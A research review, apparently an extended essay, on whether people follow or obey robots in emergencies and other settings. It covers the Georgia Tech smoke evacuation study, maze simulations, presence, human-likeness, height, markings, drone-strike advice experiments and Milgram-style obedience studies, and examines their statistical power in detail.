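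For all the volunteers, the true share of people who would follow the robot could be as low as about 87%. The effect of the robot's earlier mistake can be judged only from the 13 people who saw it, and for them the true share could be as low as about 75%. If faulty guidance led one person in ten to refuse, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about a quarter of the time.

The comparison between the two groups was also unlikely to detect a moderate effect. If everyone followed the efficient robot, at least five of the 13 people in the other group would have had to refuse for the difference to be statistically significant on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. If the mistake caused a quarter of people to refuse, five or more refusals would occur only about one time in five. An experiment would need roughly 75 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting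 a fall from 95% to 80% in the share who follow the robot.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a very large effect in this setting. In one of the group's simulations, roughly half of the people stopped following the robot after it made a mistake. If the same share had stopped here, the chance of 13 people in a row following it would be about one in 8,000.

### The earlier simulations

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) reports two online experiments. The researchers submitted the paper in March 2015, before they presented the smoke experiment. Participants had to find the only exit from a virtual maze of offices. Before starting, each chose whether to have a robot guide them. After one round, they chose again and entered a different maze.

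The robot either went directly to the exit in about 30 seconds, wandered and found the exit after about 90 seconds, or drove to a corner with no exit in sight and stopped. It did the same in the second round, although participants did not know that it would. The researchers recruited people until 30 had used the robot with each behavior in the first round, then counted how many of those 90 chose it again.

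In the first experiment, 106 people played for a $1 bonus that began to shrink after 30 seconds and ran out after 90. In the second, the researchers told 129 people to act as they would in a real emergency. They received a message to leave the building and "survived" only if they got out before a 60-second countdown ended.

| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
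| Chose it again after efficient guidance | 83% | 97% |
| Chose it again after failed guidance | 70% | About 50% |
| Difference made by failure | Not significant (p = 0.172) | Significant (p < 0.001) |

In both experiments, the share of people who said they trusted the robot fell by 53 percentage points after a failure. In the experiment that offered a bonus, 40% of the people whom the robot had failed said they trusted it in the second round, but 70% chose to use it again. What people said matched what they did more closely in the simulated emergency. There, the correlation between trusting the robot and using it in the second round was 0.745, compared with 0.422 in the bonus experiment (1 would be a perfect match). It made no significant difference whether the robot had wandered or had stopped in the wrong place.

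It was sensible for participants to stop using the robot in both experiments. Before they decided, the researchers had shown them sample results. A good robot usually earned people the full bonus, a bad one earned them nothing, and people without a robot averaged about half. The emergency version gave similar odds of survival. On those figures, the robot was worth using only if it was more than 50% likely to be good, and a robot that had just failed would probably not be.

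In comments after the simulated emergency, 13 of the 31 people who went back to a robot that had failed them gave curiosity as a reason. Others thought it would do better the second time or was still better than nothing. Curiosity is unlikely to influence many people in a burning building, so the simulation may have overstated how many would use a robot again after it failed.

The failures in these experiments were also ones people could recognise. In pilot tests, one robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, and some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes before they realised anything was wrong. Others watched a robot drive repeatedly into a wall and did not understand that it had failed. The researchers dropped these versions. The finding that people lose trust after a failure therefore applies to failures they notice, and a few participants did not notice the failure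 even in the final experiments.

### Why the results differed

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that danger may increase overtrust. Someone whose safety depends on a robot may want to believe in it, or may shift responsibility for the decision onto it. This would explain why people abandoned a faulty robot in a harmless simulation but followed one through smoke. However, the two simulations suggest the opposite. When the stake was survival instead of a bonus, fewer people chose the robot at the start, and a failure put more of them off. Many said they did not want to trust a machine with their lives. Neither comparison isolates the effect of danger, because the pretend emergency threatened nobody and its robot had arms and an emergency sign that the robot in the bonus experiment lacked.

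The volunteers at Georgia Tech may not have felt much danger either. According to Wagner, they gave the emergency low scores for realism, although their confusion scores changed noticeably. A person who suspects that the smoke is fake would see little risk in walking to the back door. The Christian Science Monitor reports that the researchers proposed this explanation along with several others: volunteers might have been polite, might have believed they had to follow the robot to complete the study, or might have trusted technology more because they were young.

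These doubts are serious because the researchers had told the volunteers that they were testing the robot's guidance. A volunteer who remembered this when the robot began pointing had an obvious reason to follow it, whatever they thought of its competence. This effect, called a demand characteristic, was weaker for the online participants. A menu let them choose between using the robot and going alone, and examples showed them that either could turn out better. Nobody gave the volunteers in the smoke a comparable reminder that they could ignore the robot.

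If fear made people follow the robot in the experiment, more would follow it in a real fire, but fewer would if they had followed because they saw through the staging. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because all 26 people followed the robot and there were no refusers' answers to compare with theirs. NPR asked whether the five people who didn't follow the robot in the variants were different in any way, and Robinette said the researchers had found nothing so far.

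Another explanation, which the researchers gave in Georgia Tech's account, is that the robot had become an "authority figure". It carried an official-looking title, the people running the study had introduced it, and it stood in the corridor as if on duty. Robinette concluded that people generally believe a robot can do what it says it can. But the robot in the simulated emergency also carried emergency signage, and about half of the people it failed refused to use it again. If authority explains the difference, it probably came from the building and the researchers as well as from the words on the robot.

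Physical presence may have contributed too. Nayyar and Wagner note that simulations may not produce the same visceral response as an emergency, and Robinette told NPR that something that comes up to you is harder to ignore than an alarm. Presence may also work more simply, because a brightly lit machine waving its arms in a smoky corridor can draw attention away from everything else. Wagner reports that the volunteers' survey answers showed they concentrated on the robot and few noticed the exit sign. If the robot distracted them, they did not choose it over the sign, and a design that left the sign easier to see might have changed the result without reducing trust in the robot.

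The two kinds of study also differed in what the robot got wrong. In the mazes, it failed to find an exit, and participants had to decide whether it could find another. At Georgia Tech, it took a poor route to a meeting room and then stood still and pointed. A person could reasonably think that a machine labelled as an emergency guide would know the exits even if it had trouble with meeting rooms. The detour had also done the volunteers little harm, whereas people in the simulations had just lost their bonus or "died". This explanation doesn't require fear or the robot's body to have a special effect. It also fits the variants, because people began to refuse when the robot made an error in the emergency task itself.

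Nayyar and Wagner's 2019 simulation, which followed the Georgia Tech procedure more closely, partly supports this reading. Without a crowd, an earlier detour reduced the share who followed a shepherding robot by only 15 percentage points, much less than the fall in the maze. A drop that small could easily have gone unnoticed among 13 volunteers. On the effect of a mistake, the physical experiment therefore conflicts with the simulated mazes but not clearly with this later simulation. Still, fewer people followed the robot online even when it had made no mistake. A quarter of the online participants ignored it, while nobody at Georgia Tech did.

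### Later experiments and missing comparisons

The Penn State work is the closest physical follow-up, and it supports the general finding that most people will follow such a robot. But Nayyar and colleagues describe no earlier mistake by their shepherding robot, so their results can't show how one would have changed people's behavior. A few people ignored the robot, so 100% is probably too high an estimate of how many will follow even a robot that has made no earlier mistakes.

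As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a physical repeat of the comparison between efficient and faulty guidance. Much of the later work has moved to virtual reality. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a pre-registered study, used a headset to replicate an earlier physical evacuation and compared people's behaviour in matched real and virtual buildings. It was the first study to check whether people respond to a robot's guidance in the same way in both. This is a better test of physical presence than comparing the smoke experiment with the mazes, because the task and the building stay the same.

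*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment designed to address several weaknesses of the smoke study. The participant meets a physical robot in the laboratory, then sees it in a virtual copy of the same room. The robot leads a tour of university buildings and tells the participant that they may leave by any exit. The participant practises this by leading the robot out of one building. In the next building, the robot makes two obvious navigation errors. A fire or an armed attacker then appears, and the robot guides the participant away from clearly marked exits. Participants who follow it have little reason to think that leaving alone is against the rules.

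The smoke experiment could not show whether the robot's form influenced anyone, because every volunteer met the same robot. The researchers never tested the robot without its "emergency" label, so the experiment doesn't support Gizmodo's claim that putting the word on a robot's side is enough to make people surrender their logic. They also didn't replace the robot with a human guide or an illuminated arrow on a stand. If a plain arrow had also sent all 26 people to the back door, the robot's body would have added nothing. If a student in a fire warden's vest had gotten lost on the way to the meeting room and still sent everyone to the back door, the result would concern people's trust in guides in general.

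An easy first step would be to repeat the faulty walk and the smoke with the same robot, and vary only what stands in the corridor when the door opens. Some volunteers would find the robot with its sign lit, some the robot without a sign, and some only a lit arrow. Any difference between how people respond to the robot without a sign and to the arrow would have to come from the robot itself, including what people remembered of its mistakes.

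In 2022, six years after the smoke experiment, Wagner and colleagues still described the effect of a robot's human-likeness on evacuees' decisions as speculative. They planned to use their virtual buildings to compare Emergie, a wheeled base with arms much like the robots in the earlier studies, with RoboThespian, which has a strongly human-like body.

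## Choosing physical presence, human likeness, size and markings

Choosing between a humanoid and a wheeled base requires experiments that change only the robot's body and keep the request and situation the same. Researchers have run such experiments on physical presence, human-likeness, size and apparent role. In almost all of them, the surroundings were calm and the robot asked people to keep practising a task, fill in a questionnaire or open a door. These experiments can show whether a feature changes compliance, but not how many people would follow a given robot out of a burning building.

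### A robot in the room or on a screen

A building manager could show directions on wall screens instead of buying a robot to give them. In an experiment published in 2011, Bainbridge and colleagues compared a humanoid robot in the room with the same robot on live video. Participants readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it on simple book-moving tasks in both conditions. They were more likely to follow an odd request when the robot was in the room, and *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of throwing books into the trash. Participants also left more space around the robot when it was physically present.

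A robot's request to turn away from the entrance an evacuee remembers also looks odd. If the 2011 result carries over to emergencies, more people would turn around for a robot in the corridor than for a screen, whether or not the robot was right. The extra space people leave around a robot also matters, because the robot then takes up more of a narrow corridor than its own width.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, made a similar comparison with a more tedious request. Participants searched grainy radar images for hostile vehicles hidden among decoys. The researchers told them to practise until they felt ready for a test, though there was no test. They also introduced a coach named Alex, who would comment on the participants' results. After every 25 images, the computer displayed a fake score just above the pass mark.

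The first four times a participant pressed the button to move on to the test, the coach urged them to keep practising, in increasingly insistent words adapted from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s. The fifth press ended the session. The researchers measured compliance as the time between the first press and the fifth. Two people ignored the coach and pressed the button five times in a row, finishing at once.

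In the first of two studies, a human or one of two robots coached each of 60 civilians, either in the same room or on live video from the next room. Those with a coach in the room went on practising for 936 seconds on average, compared with 700 seconds for those with a coach on video. This difference of about four minutes was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), but just met it when the researchers adjusted for how long each person had practised before first trying to stop (p = 0.047).

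Those two results are the same result, and it is not strong. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about zero to eight minutes for the unadjusted difference. If presence added four minutes, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about half the time. The researchers also measured compliance by the number of images people inspected after first trying to stop, and this did not differ significantly (p = 0.18). A third of the participants had a human coach, so the four-minute difference is not an estimate for robots alone.

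Reviews of multiple experiments reach different conclusions about physical presence, partly because they count different things. *The benefit of being physically present*, a 2015 survey of 33 experiments, found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression when they were in the room. It recorded the direction of each result, which gives a small, noisy experiment much the same weight as a large one. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) cites a later review of 65 studies by Deng and colleagues, in which a physical body improved people's perceptions and sometimes their performance, particularly when the robot's role was superior or subordinate to the person's.

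Two more recent meta-analyses averaged the sizes of the effects and found much smaller effects of physical presence. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues, in *Virtually the Same or Realistically Different?* (2025), included only studies comparing a robot in the room with the same kind of robot on a screen or in virtual reality. Presence had no significant effect on how human-like the robot seemed, whether people felt they were with another social being, or how engaged they were. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* pooled 30 studies with 1,944 participants to examine acceptance, which includes trust and actual use. The average correlation between presence and acceptance was 0.07, where 1 is a perfect correlation, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16.

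Even when the average effect is near zero, there can be real effects in particular situations. In both meta-analyses, results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, and neither team found out why. Esterwood and colleagues' three averages each rest on only nine to eleven studies, and their interval for engagement is wide enough to include a moderate effect. They point to an earlier meta-analysis by Roesler and colleagues in which presence changed people's observed behavior but not their reported feelings. That distinction could be important here because compliance is a behavior, but *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* tested it and found that it didn't account for the variation.

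Neither 2025 meta-analysis measured compliance with unwelcome or surprising requests, so the 2011 finding remains plausible but uncertain. Designers should not count on physical presence alone to make a robot's directions convincing.

All these comparisons concern physical presence, not embodiment. Fewer researchers have compared a robot with a bodiless voice, like the one an evacuee hears from a ceiling speaker. Haring and colleagues recommended adding a voice-only coach to future studies. In *Botson*, Abu-raddaha, Bellaire and colleagues (2026) had people solve a crossword with a small robot and with a voice assistant, and found no preference in trust. However, the study had only six participants, and the assistant had the better voice.

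### Whether looking human helps

Haring and colleagues chose three coaches to cover a range of human-likeness: a person, Nao (a doll-sized walking robot) and a Roomba (a disc-shaped robot vacuum cleaner). The Roomba had a printed shell over its controls and a camera on top, and the researchers estimated its ABOT score at 0.37, close to the bottom of the scale. Both robots had the same synthetic voice and script, and turned towards the screen and back when they gave feedback. Software ran them without a hidden operator.

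For the second study, the researchers recruited 94 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, who they thought might be more used to obeying, and analysed the results of 91. They dropped the video condition and added Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot about six feet tall.

| Coach | ABOT score | Compliance time, civilians | Compliance time, cadets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Not applicable | 1,292 seconds | 1,656 seconds |
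| Nao | 45.92 | 574 seconds | 527 seconds |
| Baxter | 27.3 | Not used | 469 seconds |
| Modified Roomba | 0.37 | 588 seconds | 685 seconds |

In both studies, people kept practising at least twice as long for the human coach as for any robot (p < 0.001 for every comparison). The differences between the robots were not significant. The robots still had some influence, since people stayed for about ten minutes on average after first trying to stop, and they searched the images as accurately as people with a human coach. The cadets were no more compliant with robots than the civilians.

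A result of "no significant difference" means little unless the experiment could have found one. There were six conditions in the first study, with ten people in each. Compliance times varied widely, and the published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 465 seconds within a condition. If each side of a comparison has *n* people and the standard deviation is *s*, the difference that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

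2.85 × *s* × √(2/*n*).

| Comparison in the civilian study | People on each side | Detectable difference | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the room or on video, all coaches | 30 | About 340 seconds | 236 seconds |
| Nao or modified Roomba | 20 | About 420 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Human or Nao | 20 | About 420 seconds | 718 seconds |
| Nao in the room or on video | 10 | About 590 seconds | Not reported |

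The study was therefore large enough to find the gap between the human and the robots, but it could easily have missed a difference of three or four minutes between the Nao and the Roomba. With only ten people on each side, it had almost no chance of showing whether presence matters more for a human-like robot than for a plain one. To be detected, that difference in the effect of presence would have had to be longer than the average person stayed with the Nao.

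In both studies, people stayed slightly longer with the Roomba, the least human-like coach. A rough pooling of the results suggests that people stayed 97 seconds less with the Nao than with the Roomba, with a 95% interval from 271 seconds less to 77 seconds more. Looking like a Nao is therefore unlikely to keep people much more than a minute longer, while the gap between the human and the robots was 12 to 20 minutes.

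The human coach differed from the robots in more than appearance, so these results don't show that a robot must look completely human before its looks make a difference. She had a natural voice, and in the second study she was a fourth-year cadet coaching mostly first-year cadets at an academy with a strict chain of command. Some of them may have been obeying her rank. The robots' feedback may also have made participants less willing to obey them, because several complained that it didn't help them learn. Haring and colleagues suggest that social norms may have kept participants from reacting the same way to the human coach.

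The researchers excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour and two whose results were extreme, which may also have affected the averages. Someone who keeps practising every time the coach asks is especially likely to run out of time, so the exclusions may have removed some of the most compliant people. The researchers do not report how many of the excluded people had each coach, so it's unclear whether the exclusions made the gap between humans and robots look larger or smaller.

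Other experiments have mostly found that human-like looks have little effect on compliance. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites four that varied a robot's human-likeness and found no significant effect. It also cites an experiment with a robot security guard, in which people complied more often if they perceived the robot as more human-like. This result concerns people's perceptions of the robot, and people inclined to cooperate with a robot may also be inclined to see it as human. In contrast, Haring and colleagues mention a study by Natarajan and Gombolay in which a robot's behaviour and human-likeness were the strongest predictors of trust and compliance.

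How a robot uses its body may matter more than whether it looks human. Haring and colleagues cite an experiment by Chidambaram and colleagues, in which people followed a robot's suggestions more often when it used gaze, gestures and closeness as well as its voice. A robot needs a body to do these things, but not necessarily a human-looking one. This fits the earlier finding that evacuees understood a robot's waving arms even when they thought of them as tentacles or cranes. On a limited budget, arms that point clearly are a better purchase than a face.

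This advice applies only to robots like those in the studies. Haring and colleagues tested no robot that scored above 46 on the ABOT scale, and proposed that later work use Sophia, which scores 62, or Geminoid, which scores 92.6. Robots that can pass for people at a glance might trigger the same habits of obedience as the human coach did. But in an evacuation, people might also mistake such a robot for a member of staff and assume that it understood the situation as a person would.

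### Whether a bigger robot gets more compliance

Haring and colleagues added Baxter because they suspected that people had found the Nao and the Roomba too small and cute to obey. A person's size affects how formidable they seem, and the researchers cite a claim that a police officer's size is an important predictor of whether people comply with requests. But Baxter had the lowest average time of all the coaches, 58 seconds shorter than the Nao's. Given the interval around that difference, Baxter is unlikely to have an advantage of more than about three minutes.

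This does not isolate height, because Baxter is also a different shape from the Nao and less human-like. Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Height*, solved this problem by building a robot from stackable modules. It was a plain service table on wheels, with rounded corners and a tablet on top. With one module in the middle it was 95 centimetres tall, and with two it was 132 centimetres. Its colour, materials and overall design stayed the same.

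The researchers recruited 44 students and assigned 22 to each height. Each student sat in an armchair and did a short computer task. A researcher then announced that the experiment was over and left to get approval for the student's course credits. The robot, which a researcher controlled remotely, drove in and stopped just over a metre away. It did not speak. The tablet invited the student to volunteer to answer 300 questions, with a chance to stop after every 25.

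Students answered an average of 132.9 questions for the short robot and 80.6 for the tall one. They also reported more discomfort with the tall robot, rating it 2.74 on a nine-point scale, compared with 1.87 for the short one. Height made no difference to how warm or competent they thought the robot was. In interviews, students more often called the short robot cute or engaging, and some found the tall one scary. None mentioned height as a reason for helping.

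Faber and colleagues conclude that height can have the opposite effect on compliance from the one it has between people, but their evidence is thin. They report p = 0.05 for the number of questions, but their test statistic, F(1, 40) = 4.00, corresponds to about 0.052, and the result for discomfort corresponds to about 0.055. Both values are slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The analysis also adjusts for the students' own height and age, and the researchers tested several outcomes, which increases the chance that one or two will appear significant by luck.

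Students agreed to help the short and tall robots at similar rates. Of the 22 students who met the short robot, 17 picked up the tablet, compared with 15 of the 22 who met the tall one (p = 0.5). The gap came from how long students kept answering. An evacuee's choice at a junction is more like picking up the tablet, because the evacuee must decide quickly whether to go along with the robot at all. If the true rates were 17 and 15 out of 22, researchers would need around 370 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

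The students were also sitting down, and nothing threatened them. The short robot was probably below their eye level and the tall one at or above it, but both would be well below the eye level of most standing adults. Faber and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred to talk to a robot that was below their eye level. They also cite a 2013 experiment by Rae and colleagues that found the opposite pattern with telepresence robots, which carry a live video call from a person elsewhere. The person on the call had less authority when the robot was shorter than the participant. Participants were responding to another human, so the ordinary effects of human height may have applied.

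Together, the studies give no reason to make a robot large to give it authority or small to make it charming. Height matters more for practical reasons. The robot has to be visible over the people in front of it, but smoke collects under the ceiling, so a sign mounted too high is the first to disappear. A designer can check both kinds of visibility in the building. A narrow mast may make the robot visible without blocking the way or looming over anyone.

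### What a label or disguise can change

Markings are cheaper to change than any other feature, and they may have the largest effect when people don't know why a robot is there. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a robot outside a locked student residence at Harvard University and had it ask passers-by to let it in. When the robot had no apparent purpose, 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the researchers disguised it as a delivery robot from an invented company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 did.

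Residents let the robot in 19% of the time without the disguise and 76% of the time with it. The groups were small, but a difference this large would rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001 on Fisher's exact test). The robot was the same in both cases, so its size and mechanics cannot explain the change. The disguise gave it an apparent employer and an everyday reason to enter the building, but no real authorisation, and the residents who opened the door had no way to check what the disguise implied.

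Groups were also much more likely than people on their own to let the robot in without its disguise, and 10 of 14 groups did so. Suspicion did not reliably stop people, as 7 of the 8 who recognised the robot as a possible bomb threat still opened the door. A survey that asked residents only whether they were wary of the robot would therefore have misrepresented the building's security.

In Robinette and Howard's virtual mall, by contrast, fire markings made little difference to how volunteers rated a guide robot. The two findings are compatible if markings work mainly by helping people understand what a robot is for. Both robots in the mall were obviously leading people to an exit, and the plainer one had "EXIT" written on its body, so volunteers learned little from the fire department's logo. A machine waiting beside a locked door could be there for any reason, but people could infer its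 purpose from the delivery disguise.

An evacuation robot is somewhere between the two. A person who sees it pointing down a corridor during an alarm can guess its purpose, but might reasonably wonder whether it is a cleaning robot that has stopped there. A sign such as "Emergency Guide Robot" could make its purpose clear. The Harvard experiment doesn't show that a sign would make people follow a route they had good reason to avoid, because the residents risked little by opening a door and had no competing plan.

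The experiment also shows that relying on labels is risky, because anyone can copy them. If residents learn to obey any machine with the right lettering, an intruder or prankster can use the same lettering. A building's management could reduce this risk by keeping its guide robots in fixed, familiar places and showing them to residents during drills, so that a strange robot with an official sign would stand out. Management should also avoid markings that imply abilities the robot lacks. For example, a fire department's logo encourages people to trust a robot too much if it receives no information from the department.

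### Advice on whether to kill

In 2024, Holbrook, Wagner and colleagues used the life-sized humanoid RoboThespian as an adviser on simulated drone strikes. Their two experiments make it possible to separate the influence of a robot's form from that of receiving any advice at all.

Each participant completed 12 rounds. In each round, they saw eight images of possible targets, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. A symbol on each image marked the target as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which kind of target it showed. The robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change their answer before deciding whether to launch a missile, and did not find out whether they had been right.

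According to UC Merced's *Study*, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. They urged participants to treat the simulation as real. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

In the first experiment, 66 people had RoboThespian in the room with them and 69 saw an animated version of the same size projected on a screen. People changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. In 61.9% of cases, the robot's disagreement also led people to reverse the decision to kill or spare that their first answer implied.

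Presence had no detectable effect on any of this. People rated the robot in the room as slightly more intelligent (4.09 versus 3.86 on a five-point scale), but it did not change their minds more often. However, the confidence interval is wide enough to allow for a threefold or even fourfold difference in how strongly the two versions of the robot shifted the odds of a reversal. The experiment therefore shows that people will defer to a robot on a screen, but it does not rule out an effect of presence.

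The second experiment was online and used three virtual robots with 423 people. The first robot was the animated humanoid. The second, an inert machine with a camera, spoke the same lines in response to people's choices. The third looked identical to the second and gave the same spoken introduction, but then displayed its answer only in a text box.

| Virtual robot | Response to the person's choices | Identifications reversed when it disagreed |
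|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Speech, facial expressions and gestures | 67.9% |
| Machine with camera | Speech | 68.9% |
| Machine with camera | None, text only | 65.1% |

Across all three robots, people reversed their identification in 67.3% of cases when the robot disagreed and in 2.2% when it agreed. The robots differed from one another by less than four percentage points. Giving the talking machine a human face and body did not make people more likely to reverse, since the talking machine's share of reversals was one point higher than the humanoid's.

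Holbrook and colleagues report a modest but significant effect of human-likeness, which they attribute largely to social behaviour rather than looks. This may overstate the effect, because their statistical model also includes the rounds in which the robot agreed. In the rounds where it disagreed, the humanoid's lead over the text-only machine was 2.8 points, with a margin of error of at least 4.5 points by a simple calculation. The researchers rightly argue that a small effect would still matter if such systems advised on thousands of real strikes, but removing the humanoid's face and voice would leave nearly all of its influence intact.

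The experiments had no condition in which people reconsidered their answers without advice. Some would have changed their minds anyway, since their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. The 65-point gap is therefore between hearing disagreement and hearing agreement, and the effect of disagreement compared with no advice could be smaller.

People overtrusted the robot, because its advice was worthless, but they had little opportunity to discover this. They were more likely to change their answers when they had been unsure and when their first answer had been wrong, which suggests that they were not simply obeying. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent also changed their answers more often. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability to do the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. They seem to have treated it as a better-informed colleague.

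This kind of deference may depend on what the robot is advising about. People expect machines to recognise images well, and Holbrook and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether a machine seems suited to its task. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality at all. One called it "a computer program" that "only sees the end goal". Participants who agreed with its advice gave their own reasons for doing so.

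The visitor at the smoky junction would similarly have to judge from the robot's appearance whether it can detect a fire and identify open exits. None of these experiments varied whether the robot looked able to do this. A designer could test the effect by giving the same robot a visible smoke sensor or a live map of the alarms, then checking whether people follow it more when the equipment works and less when it plainly doesn't.

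## Deciding whether a robot should give orders

When RoboThespian advised people on drone strikes, it told them the decisions were theirs. A building's management could instead appoint a robot as fire warden and have it order people out. This makes sense only if people would obey the robot. It also adds a danger, because an order discourages people from acting on what they can see for themselves. Most of the evidence on obedience to robots comes from adaptations of an experiment that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s.

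### Milgram's procedure

FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching text, describes the three roles in each session. An experimenter in a grey lab coat gave the instructions, the participant acted as a "teacher", and an actor played the "learner". Participants believed they were helping with research on learning and memory. Each time the learner made a mistake, the participant had to press a switch that appeared to give the learner a stronger electric shock, though the shocks were fake. If the participant hesitated, the experimenter used a fixed series of increasingly insistent prompts. More than half of the participants continued to 450 volts, after the learner had cried out in pain, screamed and finally gone silent. The procedure therefore measures how long people carry on after they want to stop, whereas a visitor in a burning building already wants to leave.

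According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, researchers can no longer take people past 150 volts, the tenth button, and must look after participants' mental state afterwards. Someone who presses all ten buttons counts as fully obedient, although nobody can know whether they would have gone on to 450 volts. Other researchers have kept the prompts but replaced the shocks with a tedious task, as Haring and colleagues did with radar images.

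### Renaming files for 80 minutes

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, had people at the University of Manitoba change the extensions of image files from .jpg to .png. Participants thought they were producing examples for a machine-learning system. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. The researchers told participants three times that they could leave whenever they thought they had supplied enough data.

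Half the participants had a human experimenter, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat. The other half had a Nao robot, 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice, which sat on a desk, looked around the room and gestured with its hands. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, a hidden operator in the next room chose its words and movements, and a blinking light on its chest hid the delays. The researchers said the robot was highly intelligent and that they were helping the engineering department test it.

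Anyone who tried to stop heard up to four prompts, according to *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), a World Economic Forum article by two of the researchers. The first two prompts gave the researchers' need for more data as a reason to continue. The last two were closer to orders: "It's essential that you continue" and "The experiment requires that you continue." If the participant still refused, the session ended. If they gave in, the prompts restarted the next time they tried to stop.

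After 80 minutes, 86% of participants with the human experimenter were still renaming files, compared with 46% of those with the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that the robot might have been broken, although they had carried on.

If the two groups were similar in size, the smallest that could produce these percentages are 14 people with the human, of whom 12 obeyed, and 13 with the robot, of whom 6 obeyed. With groups that small, the 95% interval for the gap runs from 4 to 65 percentage points. The human probably had more influence than this robot, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the advantage was small or large.

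The same laboratory then compared different robot bodies. In *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots* (2015), Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young used a Nao, a Roomba and a machine that looked like a computer server with lights and sounds. Of the 32 participants, 44% obeyed. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) combined the laboratory's experiments and found no effect of the robot's body on obedience. The Nao was obeyed by 46% of its participants, the Roomba by 38% and the server by 50%. The figures for the Nao and the human experimenter are identical to those from 2013, so they probably describe the same people and should not count as a second confirmation.

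No robot got more obedience than the server, which had no face or limbs. This agrees with Haring and colleagues' finding that a Roomba kept people practising about as long as a Nao did. However, with 32 people divided among three bodies, each group had only about ten, and a result of 50% in a group of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 81%. Geiskkovitch's team suggests that obedience depends more on how much authority people think the robot has than on its form. The evidence for this is a correlation, and people who have just spent 80 minutes obeying a machine may credit it with authority to explain their obedience.

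In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the file-renaming experiment in Poland with Pepper, a humanoid robot about twice as tall as the Nao. Participants who paused for more than ten seconds received a prompt. This time, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed the human. A 12-point gap is statistically significant only with roughly 115 or more people in each group, so it is safer to treat the result as a sign that the human's advantage may be modest than as a measurement of its size.

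People also worked less efficiently for the robot. According to SWPS University, where the experiment took place, they took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 seconds under the human, and changed 224 files instead of 355. If everyone had taken 3.6 times as long over each file, output in the same time would have fallen by more than 70%, but it fell by 37%. A few people who worked extremely slowly may have raised the average time. The lower output is also not entirely due to slow work, because people who gave up early would have changed fewer files.

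Slow compliance would matter more in an evacuation. A person may obey an order to leave but stop to pack a bag first, so anyone testing a robot warden should measure how long people take to leave as well as how many do.

### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

In the experiment closest to Milgram's own, people obeyed a humanoid robot as much as others obeyed a professor. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, used the shortened Milgram procedure with 40 people, after screening out anyone who might recognise the set-up. A professor gave orders to half of them and the robot to the other half.

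In each group, 18 of the 20 participants pressed all ten buttons and two withdrew. The two in the robot group refused at the eighth button, and the two in the professor's group refused at the seventh and ninth. The researchers concluded that it made no difference who gave the orders.

That conclusion is too strong for an experiment with 40 people. If 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, obedience to the robot would have had to fall to 11 of 20 for Fisher's exact test to show a significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 21 percentage points in either direction. The experiment does establish that many people will take such an order from a robot, since the lower limit for the robot group's obedience rate is 68%. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a robot.

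### Why the robot matched the human only once

| Experiment | Obeyed the human | Obeyed the robot |
|---|---|---|
| File renaming with Nao (2013) | 86% | 46% |
| Apparent shocks with a humanoid robot (2023) | 90% | 90% |
| File renaming with Pepper (2025) | 75% | 63% |

Chance could explain much of the disagreement. The 12-point gap from 2025 lies inside the intervals for both earlier experiments, so a human may have a modest advantage in all three. The smaller gap in the second file-renaming experiment is weak evidence that Pepper's size helped, because the human also did worse there, and Haring and colleagues found no benefit from a six-foot robot.

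The shock experiment also had a ceiling effect, meaning that scores were so high that a real difference had little room to appear. If almost anyone will go through with ten small steps, the procedure can't measure which experimenter has more authority. All four refusals came near the end, so a longer series of buttons might have separated the groups. But groups can also match without a ceiling effect. When an animated character and a human on a video call each asked people to do up to 18 embarrassing things, such as dancing like a chicken, about 45% in both groups did all of them.

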